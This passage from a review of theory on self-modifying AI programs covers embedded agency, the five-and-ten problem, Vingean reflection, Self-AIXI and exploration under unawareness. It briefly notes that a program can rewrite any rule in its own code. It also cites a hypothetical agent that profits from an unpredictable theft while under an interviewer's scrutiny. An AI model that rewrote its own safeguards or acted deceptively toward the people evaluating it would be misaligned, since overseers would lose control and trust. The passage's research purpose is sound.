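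The claim that an algorithm cannot go beyond its ontology also depends on the level of description. A robot that works with camera pixels and motor signals may have no entry for "cracking coconuts", but some sequence of motor signals cracks one. A program could describe LEGO by the position of each small piece of plastic, and cutting a brick would then be another rearrangement. For a program that edits its own bytes, every possible rewrite is a combination of values it already has. Roli and colleagues could answer that such a program would lack a way to identify the combinations that matter. This is a serious problem of search and judgement, but they have not shown that algorithms can never solve it.

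One objection they consider is that learning programs find patterns nobody told them about. They reply that designers still choose the variables and the measure of success. Another is that programs often surprise us, and they reply that a surprising result can still follow by deduction from the code. These replies make their position hard to test, since anything an algorithm finds will count as implicit in its set-up. They call a third objection "quite serious": there may be no experiment that can tell true agency from a sophisticated imitation. They defend their account mainly by arguing that it explains more. They also accept that a formal model can always be extended to include a new behaviour, although the process never ends. For an agent that can extend its own model, this might be enough.

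Game-playing programs can find new strategies within a fixed set of possibilities. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a move by the Go program AlphaGo, unexpectedly large bets by the poker program Libratus, and a strategy in the board game Diplomacy that abandons the player's home territory, none of which expert players had anticipated. All three were within the rules, so they do not refute Roli and colleagues. But a self-improving program may need only this kind of novelty, because its useful rewrites also lie within a known set of possible programs.

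*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on unusual uses of objects. Its 14,000 tasks come from a database of about 4,000 objects and more than 150,000 uses, each linked to a part of the object and its physical properties. A language model helped build the database. The ten models tested could often pick a plausible object, but performance fell by over 60% when they also had to identify the right part or property. Uncommon uses were especially difficult. Increasing model size soon stopped improving performance, and a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, outperformed models from the GPT-5 family at finding new tools.

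In a preliminary test, Qian and colleagues told a model to list the available tools, break each into parts, and work out the physical properties and possible uses of every part. On a five-point scale, the average score for physical accuracy rose only from 3.44 to 3.54, and the model did worse on creativity. Systematic listing therefore helped little with the step that needed a new idea. These results come from particular models, some of which have since been surpassed, and they are not evidence that the weakness is permanent. The database itself shows that an algorithm can help list a great many uses, though nobody can certify that the list is complete.

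### What counts as an option

So far, "option" has variously meant a string of bytes, a design or a result. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) reviews what decision theorists have taken options to be and finds that the obvious answers fail.

If an agent's options are the acts it can perform, each act can be described in many ways, and the choice of description affects its expected utility. Schwarz imagines a person who finds a bush and does not know whether its berries are blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. To calculate an option's expected utility, the person weights each outcome by its probability given that the option's description is true.

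Suppose that eating a blueberry is worth 1, eating a poisonous tutsan berry is worth −100, and a person is 90% sure that the berries on a bush are tutsan berries. "Eat a blueberry" has an expected utility of 1 because it assumes that the berry is a blueberry. "Eat a berry from this bush" has an expected utility of −89.9. The person should use the second description to decide, even if the berry is in fact a blueberry.

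"Install a faster planner" has the same defect as "eat a blueberry". It sounds like an excellent option because success is part of the description. But the program has to choose a particular piece of code to install, and that code may turn out to be a faster planner or may crash.

Schwarz sets out several conditions that a good set of options might satisfy. The agent should be able to make each option true, every act the agent could perform should correspond to some option, and no option should be a vaguer version of another. The agent should also be able to become certain of an option merely by deciding on it. Suppose a person has two berries and knows that one is a blueberry and the other a tutsan berry, but not which is which. The person may know that some available decision would result in eating the blueberry. Under this last condition, "eat the blueberry" is still not an option, because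 deciding on it would not settle which berry to pick up.

The program is in the same position when it knows that a better planner exists somewhere among the $2^{8000}$ codes. It can choose to search, but it cannot choose to install the better planner until it has found one.

These conditions tend to conflict. Schwarz borrows the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman, who adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle and so chooses among thousands of slightly different postures. Descriptions such as "shoot at the target" are too vague to distinguish them. A description of the forces in his joints would distinguish them, but he could not recognise his own choice in it. Some philosophers have proposed that the options are internal events, such as decisions or attempts, instead of outward acts. This does not help much, because "try to hit the target" is just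 as vague.

Jeffrey suggested treating an option as a gamble. A robot might have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying where it is with probability 0.2, rather than the option of simply moving left. Schwarz asks where the robot would get these numbers, which have to change whenever it learns something about the floor.

He proposes that the options be bare labels, one for each internal command, and that everything else be a belief about what follows from choosing them. The label for a certain motor command describes nothing, but the robot can learn from experience that it usually moves left after choosing that label, and that it does so less often on a slippery floor.

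On this view, an agent with a fixed set of commands can have a complete list of options and still know very little about what they would achieve. Schwarz also considers an agent that believes its options are A and B when they are A and C, and both B and C would be better than A. Decision theory should not tell it to choose B, which it cannot do, or C, which it does not know about. Labels help only if they match the commands the agent has. An agent that adds a new arm or output channel needs labels for the new commands, and then has to learn what those commands do.

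### In principle or only in practice

| Claim | What a machine can do | Where it fails | In principle or in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Print all programs of a given length in order | It runs out of time | In practice |
| Undecidability | Print every program and judge many of them | No procedure judges all of them correctly | In principle without a time limit; with one, a matter of cost |
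| No clear boundary | List its own commands | It cannot list everything they might bring about | In practice, as far as anyone has shown |
| Missing concepts | List the option as code | It cannot describe the option in its present terms | In principle until it acquires the concept |
| Change over time | List the codes of later versions | It cannot already have the ideas it will get later | In principle for ideas, but not for code |

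Of the five limits, only undecidability rests on a mathematical theorem, and it is a weaker limit when there is a deadline. The limits on concepts and later ideas hold almost by definition, but an agent can overcome any particular one by learning. None of the five rules out finding useful changes. In principle, a program of fixed length could list every version of itself and run each until the deadline, but it would need a vastly larger computer and far more time than it has.

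## Predicting a changed version of oneself from the inside

Suppose the program with 1,000 hours left has found rewrite B and has its full code. Whether it should install B depends on how many points it would earn afterwards. Running B in full would reveal that number, but would use up the 950 hours that would remain. A more powerful successor would take even longer to simulate. If a change would move the program to a processor twice as fast, its present processor would need about two hours to reproduce each hour of the successor's work.

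The program could instead run B for one hour and assume later hours will be similar. This gives a good estimate if the job hardly varies, but not if B fails on rare tasks or runs out of memory after a week.

### A copy inside the original

Storage is a second limit. An agent that already fills its computer's memory has no room for a complete running copy of itself.

The code alone takes up much less space. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe how a program can even carry its own code. No finite text can contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else, but a program can contain a template with a gap and an instruction to print the template with its own text in the gap. With the right wording, the output is the program's entire code. Programmers call such a program a quine. They can extend the method to write a program that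 runs its own code instead of printing it.

Having its own code is not enough for a program to predict what it will decide. If it runs a copy of itself from the present moment to predict its next decision, the copy will also start by running a copy, and so on without end. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same loop for two agents that each simulate the other. A time limit stops the loop, but the copy may run out of time before it reaches a decision.

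An agent can also reason about its code without running it, as a mathematician can prove that a procedure sorts every list correctly without testing each one. This reasoning can go wrong even in a very simple case where the agent knows all the facts.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant write both the agent, A, and its world, U, as short programs that can refer to each other's code:

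```
U:  if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

A:  for a fixed time, look for proofs of statements like
      "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
    if there is a proof with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

Here $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though it is designed to take the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 would bring more.

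The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. With $\Box P$ standing for "P has a proof", the theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

By Löb's theorem, even a reliable formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. This makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor's proofs.

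In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent's search would reach.
2. The agent finds it, with $x = 5$ and $y = 0$. Since $x > y$, the agent returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not return 10. In logic, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
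5. So if P has a proof, P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry it out too.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though it contains no logical error. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true only because the agent takes the $5 instead. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent finds the proof by searching longer.

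The example is slightly rigged, because finding a proof can only lead this agent to the $5. A fairer example would use an agent that looks for any proof of what each action brings, starting with the shortest, and takes the better action. That agent would take the $10 here, because the correct proof is very short. But if the world behaved the same way and were harder to analyse, the correct proof would be longer and the spurious one hardly any longer, so the agent would find the spurious proof first.

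Using probabilities instead of proofs causes a different problem. An agent usually evaluates an action by calculating the probability of each result given that it takes the action. If the agent is certain that it will not take the action, this calculation divides zero by zero.

### Uncertainty and random exploration

An agent that knows its code perfectly can still be slightly uncertain what it will do, because its hardware could always fail. Demski and Garrabrant find that this uncertainty is often not enough to fix the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%.

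Even when a little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, the answer may be unreasonable. For example, an agent might almost always take the left path, and go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would correctly predict that going right would end badly, since its circuits would be damaged in that case, but this is no reason to think the right path is worse.

Another remedy, called epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that every action sometimes gets tried. If the agent faces similar choices often enough, it learns from experience what each action leads to. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it may treat the results as a special case. One way to ensure this is to have the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of its next action.

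An action taken unpredictably can have different results from the same action taken as a matter of policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A rare random theft might profit the agent, because the interviewer could not have predicted it or might not think it worth punishing. An agent whose code makes it steal whenever it can would not get the job.

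### Comparing "change" with "do not change"

A program deciding whether to rewrite itself faces the same kind of choice. Installing the rewrite, B, corresponds to taking the $10, and carrying on unchanged corresponds to taking the $5. If the program can deduce from its own code that it will carry on unchanged, then "if I install B, I will earn nothing" and "if I install B, I will earn a million points" are both true in the logician's sense, because the program will not install B. Neither statement helps it decide. If it acts on the first, it never installs B and never finds out what B would have earned.

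Random exploration is poorly suited to this choice because it relies on facing similar choices many times. A bad rewrite may stop the program permanently, and after a good one, a different program faces the next choice.

Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that even with complete knowledge of a very simple world, it is unclear how an agent inside it should work out what would follow from an action it will not take. People do this without a theory. Someone who knows they will take the $10 can still see that taking the $5 would leave them with less. Demski and Garrabrant do not expect the ability to infer its own actions to make a real machine fail.

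An engineer outside the problem can easily compare the old program with the new one by running them on separate machines and seeing which earns more. Formal models often assume a similar separation. Everitt and colleagues' model, for instance, specifies what would follow from every policy the agent could name, regardless of which one it will choose. An embedded agent has to construct such a model itself. At a minimum, its prediction for "install B" should depend on what B does and not on whether the agent expects to install it.

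### Expecting good results without predicting actions

Even with a sound way to compare the two options, the program may be unable to predict what a more capable successor would do. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly could play as well as it did by making those moves. A person with the code and centuries of time could work out each move by hand, but far too slowly for a real game.

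Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves against Kasparov, but they had good reason to run it. Yudkowsky (2016) explains in *Vingean reflection* that they knew how it searched through possible continuations of the game, so they could conclude that it was trying, effectively, to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* describes how someone can become more sure of a game's result while becoming less sure of the next move.

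Vinge's principle, named after the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, holds that an agent must usually approve a successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) explains that an agent that could predict its smarter successors in detail would already be as smart as they are. The agent therefore has to reason about them in general terms, for example by showing that a successor will check that any action serves the goal before taking it.

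An agent already reasons this way whenever it decides to keep thinking. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes a chess player that can reason about itself and is deciding whether to think for another minute. The player cannot predict what it will think, because if it could, it would not need the extra minute. But it would not continue if it expected those thoughts to be aimed at losing.

Standard decision theory has trouble representing an agent that predicts a changed version of itself, because it assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant note that such an agent could not know that its future self will act rationally without also knowing which actions that self will take. The formal models that avoid this assumption cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough result rather than the best one.

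In some cases the general argument is easy. Suppose B doubles the speed of a routine that takes up a third of the program's running time. Each task then takes five-sixths as long as before, so the program earns 12 points an hour instead of 10. If the routine only sorts lists, the program can also predict what B's version will return, because every correct sorting routine returns the same list. The argument is much harder for a rewrite that changes how the program chooses what to do, because the program has to show that the new method makes better choices.

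### Judging a better prediction model

One change of this kind is to replace the model with which an agent predicts the world. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an agent cannot judge such a change by its usual forward-looking calculation. The agent values an action $a$, after a history $h$, by averaging over what it might observe next:

$$v(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao)$$

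Here $\rho$ is the agent's current prediction model, which gives the probability of each observation $o$. If a new model disagrees with $\rho$, the agent works out the consequences of adopting the new model by assuming that $\rho$ is right.

For example, the program might receive large and small tasks and have to prepare for one kind in advance. It earns 10 points for each task of the kind it prepared for and nothing for the others. Its present model predicts that 70% of tasks will be large, and a new model predicts 40%. With the present model, the program prepares for large tasks and expects to earn 7 points per task. With the new model, it would prepare for small tasks, which would earn only 3 points per task by the present model's estimate. The program therefore rejects the new model. If 40% is correct, it will earn 4 points per task on average when it could have earned 6.

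Hibbard answers that an agent has to judge prediction models against what has already happened. If 41 of the last 100 tasks were large, the new model assigns that record a probability about 60 million times higher than the present model does. He treats updating the prediction model as part of how the agent works, not as an action it chooses for its expected utility.

An agent that gives some weight to both models is in a better position because it can work out how much finding out which one is right would help it prepare. This works only for models the agent has already thought of.

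Hibbard raises a related difficulty about computing power. An agent that approximates its calculations would do better with a faster computer, but it cannot use its present one to work out what it would conclude with the faster one, at least not before it has to act.

He proposes that the agent learn a statistical model of itself. It looks back at each past step $i$ and scores it by the utility that followed, up to the present step $t$. Leaving aside his more elaborate choice of utility function, the score is

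$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}} \sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u(h_j)$$

where $u(h_j)$ is the utility at step $j$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The division puts short and long stretches on the same scale. The agent then learns to predict the score from the action, and picks the action with the highest prediction. If the hours it spent speeding up its own code usually led to higher scores, it will expect the same next time. It does not have to simulate its successor or assume anything about what form the successor will take.

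Hibbard's supporting example is an approximate relationship that Ferreira found in 2013 between how many moves ahead a chess program searches and its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. Designers can use the relationship to estimate how strong a deeper-searching program will be before they build it. But such estimates require experience of similar changes. A self-modifying program could learn little about a new way of representing plans from a record of upgrades to faster processors, and before its first self-modification it has no record at all.

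### Self-AIXI

Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied an idealised agent that learns to predict its own behaviour. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that works out the best action only for the present step and assumes that afterwards it will behave as it predicts it will:

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h) \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

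$Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$ is the agent's expected reward if it takes action $a$ now and then follows policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. The weights $w$ express how probable the agent finds each environment, and the weights $\omega$ express how probable it finds each policy as a description of its own behaviour. After each action, the agent gives more weight to the policies that assigned that action a high probability.

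The agent improves because each action it picks is at least as good, by its own estimate, as what it expected itself to do. The action then becomes part of the history, and the agent learns to expect slightly better behaviour from itself. Catt and colleagues prove that the expected performance of Self-AIXI, which no computer could run in full, approaches AIXI's over time. The proof requires that Self-AIXI's own policy be among the policies the agent considers, and that its behaviour not be much further from optimal after an action it seldom takes than after its usual ones. They conjecture that the second condition normally holds.

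They also compared rough versions of the two agents in five small games. At every step, both versions simulated 500 possible futures. The AIXI version chose its later actions in these futures at random, while the Self-AIXI version used its predictions of its own behaviour. Each agent played one run of 10,000 steps per game. The average rewards over the last 2,000 steps were:

| Game | AIXI version | Self-AIXI version |
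|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Self-prediction helped in the first three games and made no significant difference in the other two. Each game was run only once, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. The AIXI version can also reach the best possible performance with more data and computing power.

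Self-AIXI models its environment and its own behaviour separately, so it can evaluate an action without dividing zero by zero, even when it is sure it will not take that action. But this separation depends on Self-AIXI being outside its environment, as AIXI is. Its self-model also describes its actions, not its code. Self-AIXI can follow its own gradual improvement, but if a rewrite suddenly changed how it plans, its past actions would be a poor guide to what it would do next.

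### A proposed threshold for self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues argue that lasting self-improvement requires an agent to be able to simulate its own workings. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while machines above it can build others at least as complex as themselves. Building on this idea, Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improving programs, based on introspection. By introspection they mean the ability to simulate one's own operation and use the result to choose changes, with or without conscious experience.

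Their formal program turns its present code, $e$, into its successor's code, $e'$, in three steps:

$$e' = M(V(f_T(e)))$$

The simulator $f_T$ runs the code for at most $T$ steps, the evaluator $V$ assesses the run, and the modifier $M$ writes the new code. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can apply such a procedure to itself. The time limit ensures that the simulation ends, but the evaluation excludes anything that would happen after step $T$.

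Their conjecture is that a system can keep modifying itself indefinitely only if it starts with this structure. They prove several results about the formal version:

- A program of this kind can eventually turn itself into any other program.
- A program that can edit every part of itself, works out its own edits and gets no outside help in reading its code must contain a description of itself and the means to expand it.
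- By Rice's theorem, no evaluator can correctly decide in every case whether a change is an improvement.

The first result is weaker than it sounds, because the program in the proof accepts every change and steps through all possible texts in order until it reaches the one it is to become. Even for texts of 1,000 bytes, no computer could get through the list. The result still matters for safety. Since a program can rewrite any rule in its own code, a rule that must never change has to be enforced by something the program cannot edit.

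The second result does not cover an ordinary program that gets a copy of its source file from the operating system. Zhang and colleagues accept this but regard such a program as dependent on outside support. That dependence may not matter to an engineer who only wants the program to keep improving.

They also connect their program to Schmidhuber's proof-based Gödel machine. They replace the evaluator with a proof checker and the modifier with a proof search, and supply a set of axioms and a formal utility function. The program then makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine, in the same order, so the Gödel machine's guarantee applies to it too. This is not very surprising, since the new parts come from the Gödel machine's design.

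Zhang and colleagues review studies of language models with conflicting results. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did after training on examples of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some inside information. Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models' judgements about language and found no such advantage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves. One obstacle they name is that a model has far too many weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to read at once. Another is that agents built on language models often rewrite the software around the model but not the model itself.

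Zhang and colleagues ran no experiments, and their conjecture remains untested. To test it, researchers would have to vary how well a system can predict its own behaviour and measure how long the system keeps improving.

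## Reasoning about changes not yet thought of

The program can run rewrite B, test it or try to prove something about it only after finding B's code. It has to decide whether to spend the next hour looking before it can do any of these things.

### Uncertainty and unawareness

A program that has B's code and thinks B has a 50% chance of working is uncertain about B, while a program that is unaware of B has no probability for "B works", not even zero.

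Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, explains why an agent's unawareness of an event should not be represented as zero probability. An agent that gives an event zero probability is certain it will not happen, and would bet all its wealth against it. An agent that is unaware of the event is also unaware of its opposite, so it cannot bet on either. In principle, an observer can tell the two agents apart, because the unaware agent acts as if neither the event nor its opposite could ever pay out.

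The formal work is mostly about agents that know there may be more options to find.

### A model with an explore action

Economists and engineers often describe repeated choice with a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s,s',a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s,s',a)$ for that step. The standard model assumes that the agent knows every action. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, drop this assumption. Their model keeps the states $S$, actions $A$, probabilities $P$ and rewards $R$, but $S$ and $A$ now include states and actions that the agent has never thought of. The actions possible in state $s$ form the set $g_A(s)$. The agent starts out aware only of the states in $S_0$ and, in each of these, only of the actions in $g_0(s)$. It can perform an action only if it is aware of it. The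 other new parts describe exploration:

- $a_0$ is the explore action, which is available in every state and leaves the state unchanged;
- $D(j,t,s)$ is the discovery probability, the chance that exploring in state $s$ reveals a new action when $j$ actions remain undiscovered there and the agent has already explored $t-1$ times without success;
- $R^+(s)$ and $R^-(s)$ are the rewards for exploring and finding something, and for exploring and finding nothing.

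In chess, for example, exploring means thinking. A player who thinks and finds no new move has lost time, which makes $R^-$ low, while a player who finds one may be thrilled.

Halpern and colleagues assume that $D$ never falls as $j$ rises, since it should be easier to find something when there is more to find. For simplicity, they assume $D$ is the same in every state, so they write it as $D(j,t)$. How $D$ changes with $t$ depends on the problem. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone has less surface left to check after each failure, so $D$ rises. A mathematician who keeps failing to prove a statement may start to doubt that a proof exists, so $D$ falls. If each attempt is a random draw from the same collection, $D$ stays constant.

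The model does not specify the larger collection the agent searches. All of a mathematician's possible proofs are, in principle, English texts, but mathematicians don't think of themselves as searching through texts. They try out proof techniques, and the techniques they can think of change as they learn more. Halpern and colleagues therefore use the single action $a_0$ to represent the whole search process.

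The agent aims for near-optimal play. For any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, it should eventually earn an average reward within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The best possible average reward is what an agent could earn if it knew every action, including those this agent has not found.

### When exploring is enough

Suppose that one useful action remains undiscovered. The chance that the agent explores $T$ times and still misses it is

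$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(1 - D(1,t)\bigr)$$

What happens to this product as $T$ grows depends on the sum of the discovery probabilities, $\Psi(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} D(1,t)$. If each $D(1,t)$ is below 1 and the sum stays finite however long the agent explores, the product never falls below some positive number. The agent then has a fixed chance of never finding the action. Halpern and colleagues prove that in this case no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play. (If there is only one state and several actions are missing, the condition applies to $D(j,t)$ instead.)

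The result holds even if the agent knows how many actions exist and what the reward for the missing one would be. Similarly, someone can be sure that a proof of a famous conjecture would be very valuable without knowing how to prove it.

If the sum grows without limit, the chance of missing the action shrinks towards zero, because $1-x$ is never more than $e^{-x}$ and the product is therefore at most $e^{-\Psi(T)}$. Halpern and colleagues give an algorithm, URMAX, that learns near-optimal play whenever this condition holds. It adapts an earlier algorithm, RMAX, which assumes that any action it has not tried enough pays the highest possible reward. This optimism makes the agent try everything. URMAX works as follows:

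1. It guesses the number of states, the number of actions, the highest reward, and how long a good policy needs to reach its average reward.
2. It tries each known action in each state until it has a good estimate of what the action does.
3. It explores each state $K_0$ times, then sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so that it never explores there again.
4. If it finds more states or actions, or a higher reward, than it guessed, it starts again with larger guesses. Otherwise it follows the policy it has learned for a while, then raises the guesses anyway and repeats.

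The number of explorations is the smallest that brings the sum up to a target:

$$K_0 = \min\left\{M : \sum_{t=1}^{M} D(1,t) \ge \ln\frac{4N}{\delta}\right\}$$

where $N$ is the guessed number of states. By the inequality above, exploring this often leaves at most a $\delta/4N$ chance of missing every new action in a state that has one. The agent does not need to know how many actions there are, which is just what an agent without a list lacks.

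The learning speed depends on how fast the sum grows. In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) show that the agent can learn near-optimal play in polynomial time if and only if $\Psi(T) \ge m_1 \ln T + m_2$ for some constants $m_1 > 0$ and $m_2$. Polynomial time means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the number of states and $1/\delta$. If the sum grows only like $\ln(\ln T + 1)$, the time is exponential in $1/\delta$. Rong and colleagues conclude that human engineers should design a robot's actions if automatic discovery would take exponential time.

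### Three ways to look for one change

Suppose the program is looking for a single hidden improvement. The chance of finding it on attempt $t$ might be constant at 0.02, or it might fall as $1/(t+1)$ or as $1/(t+1)^2$. The table gives the chance that the program has found the improvement by attempt $t$.

| Chance on attempt $t$ | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 | Attempts for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
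| 0.02 | 18.3% | 86.7% | Over 99.99% | 342 |
| $1/(t+1)$ | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 999 |
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | 45.5% | 49.5% | Just under 50% | Never |

If each attempt has a constant 2% chance of success, the probability of failing $T$ times in a row is $0.98^T$. If attempt $t$ instead has a $1/(t+1)$ chance, that probability is $\frac12 \times \frac23 \times \frac34 \times \cdots \times \frac{T}{T+1}$, which cancels to $1/(T+1)$. The second search starts much better, with a 50% chance on the first attempt, but after about 280 attempts the first search is more likely to have succeeded.

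The search with $1/(t+1)^2$ is an example from Halpern and colleagues. Most of the terms again cancel, and the probability of failing $T$ times in a row is

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{1}{T+1}\right)$$

which is always more than one half. If the known action pays 10 points and the hidden one pays 12, no algorithm can expect an average above 11.

URMAX's rule for $K_0$ is slightly conservative. To reduce the chance of a miss to 0.001, it requires the attempts' success probabilities to sum to about 6.9. This takes 346 attempts if the probability is a constant 0.02 and 1,525 if it is $1/(t+1)$. If it is $1/(t+1)^2$, the sum never exceeds 0.65, so no number of attempts is enough.

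These theorems concern unlimited time, so they can mislead an agent with a deadline. If each attempt has a constant 0.0001 chance of finding the improvement, the chances sum to infinity and URMAX would eventually succeed. In 1,000 attempts, however, that search has only a 9.5% chance of finding it, while the search with chance $1/(t+1)^2$ has almost 50%. A program that generates 1,000-byte codes at random also has a constant discovery probability, so the improvement is learnable under the theorem. But if only one code is useful, the program needs about $10^{2409}$ attempts for a 99.9% chance of finding it.

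### Applying the model to self-modification

Rong and colleagues used the model to teach a humanoid robot to walk. An action was a sequence of joint movements over time. With only ten basic movements and up to 20 time slots, there are about $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ such sequences, and most make the robot lose control and fall. Rong and colleagues count an action as useless if it destroys the robot, leaves it uncontrollable or changes nothing. They say the robot is aware of an action once it has identified that action as potentially useful, either because a designer programmed the action in or because the robot simulated it. The robot discovered several ways of walking, forwards and backwards, some efficient and some not.

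The model suits a robot's movements because the robot's designers understand the collection it is searching. The same is true of a helicopter's controls, where a random search of a finite set gives a constant $D$. A program looking for a better way to think has no such collection to measure, but URMAX always takes $D$ as an input. Halpern and colleagues describe $D$ as the agent's subjective probability but do not say how the agent should arrive at it.

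Early failures hardly distinguish a search that is sure to succeed eventually from one that may never succeed. If an improvement exists, a search with a constant 0.02 chance of finding it on each attempt fails 20 times in a row with probability 67%, and a search whose chance on attempt $t$ is $1/(t+1)^2$ does so with probability 52%. The difference is clear after 200 failures, which have probabilities of 1.8% and 50%, but reaching that point takes many more attempts. A mistake about $D$ also leads to false confidence. A program that assumes a constant chance of 0.02 will stop after 346 failures, when it calculates a 99.9% probability that no improvement is left. If the chance was really $1/(t+1)^2$, it would have missed an existing improvement about half the time.

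The assumption that more undiscovered actions make discovery easier also matters. Halpern and colleagues construct a family of problems that violates it, with $D(j,t) = 1/(t+j)$. The problem with $i$ actions contains rewards from 1 to $i$, so the problems with the largest rewards are also those where finding anything is hardest. An agent that knows there are at most ten actions can be 95% sure of finding a new one, if there is one, within 190 attempts. Without an upper limit, the agent can never be sure, because however long it has searched without success, it may be in a problem so large that this much failure had at least a 90% chance of happening, and in which it is earning a tenth of what it could. Large improvements to a program may well be like this, if they are harder to find than small ones.

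Another difficulty is that finding and installing a better search method changes $D$, because the program's successor may find things the old version never would. The model can partly accommodate this, because the full form $D(j,t,s)$ lets the discovery probability depend on the state, and one could treat every version of the program as a separate state. But the program would then have to start with a discovery probability for versions of itself that it cannot yet describe.

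URMAX also learns what an action does by repeating it. Its worst-case rule sets the number of trials in each state at

$$K_1 = \max\left(\left\lceil\frac{4NTR_{\max}}{\epsilon}\right\rceil^3,\; \left\lceil 8\ln^3\frac{8Nk}{\delta}\right\rceil\right) + 1$$

where $k$ is the guessed number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward, and $T$ is the time a good policy needs to reach its average. Even with one state, two actions, $T=1$, a highest reward of 12 points and an $\epsilon$ of 1 point, this means trying the new action 110,593 times. A program could not install a rewrite that often in 1,000 hours.

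The model is most useful for showing that an agent can reason about whether to search without knowing what it will find, or even how many things there are to find, as long as it knows something about how well its searching works. When there is a deadline, the time each further attempt takes also matters.

### Beliefs after a discovery

Finding a new possibility can change what an agent should believe about the old ones. Suppose the program is diagnosing why it is slow, and it assigns probability 2/3 to its sorting routine and 1/3 to its planner. It then generates a new hypothesis, that it might be spending its time waiting for the disk.

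Bayesian learning, the standard account of how evidence should change beliefs, has no rule for this. An agent that learns that $A$ is true changes its probability for $B$ to $P(B \mid A)$, the share of $A$'s old probability in which $B$ was also true. The program had not assigned a probability to the disk. If it was certain that the cause was either the sorting routine or the planner, updating this way would keep it certain forever.

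Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent's hypotheses as experts whom it trusts to different degrees. If the agent gives an expert an initial weight of 1/8, its total prediction loss will exceed that expert's by at most $\log_2 8$, or three bits. This guarantee is one of the main attractions of Bayesian learning, but it does not cover experts the agent has not thought of.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give a theory of how beliefs should change as awareness grows. The theory starts from an agent's preferences between gambles. Its new axiom is that the agent's ranking of lotteries, which have known odds, does not depend on which acts it is currently considering. From this and more familiar axioms they derive rules for updating beliefs. The central rule keeps the ratios between the old probabilities:

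$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}$$

where $P$ is the agent's probability before the discovery, $P^+$ is its probability afterwards, and $A$ and $B$ are incompatible possibilities that it already had in mind. The sorting routine should therefore stay twice as likely as the planner. The program might end up with 60% for the sorting routine, 30% for the planner and 10% for the disk.

It might also end up with 20%, 10% and 70%. As Schipper points out, the rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility gets. This makes the rule less useful to an agent choosing where to look next, which wants to know whether the disk is worth an hour of its time.

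In a 2017 experiment, Ma and Schipper tested the assumption that attitudes to risk stay the same as awareness grows, and could not reject it. However, the new possibilities were extra lottery outcomes, not ideas that might change how someone sees a whole problem.

### Cases against fixed ratios

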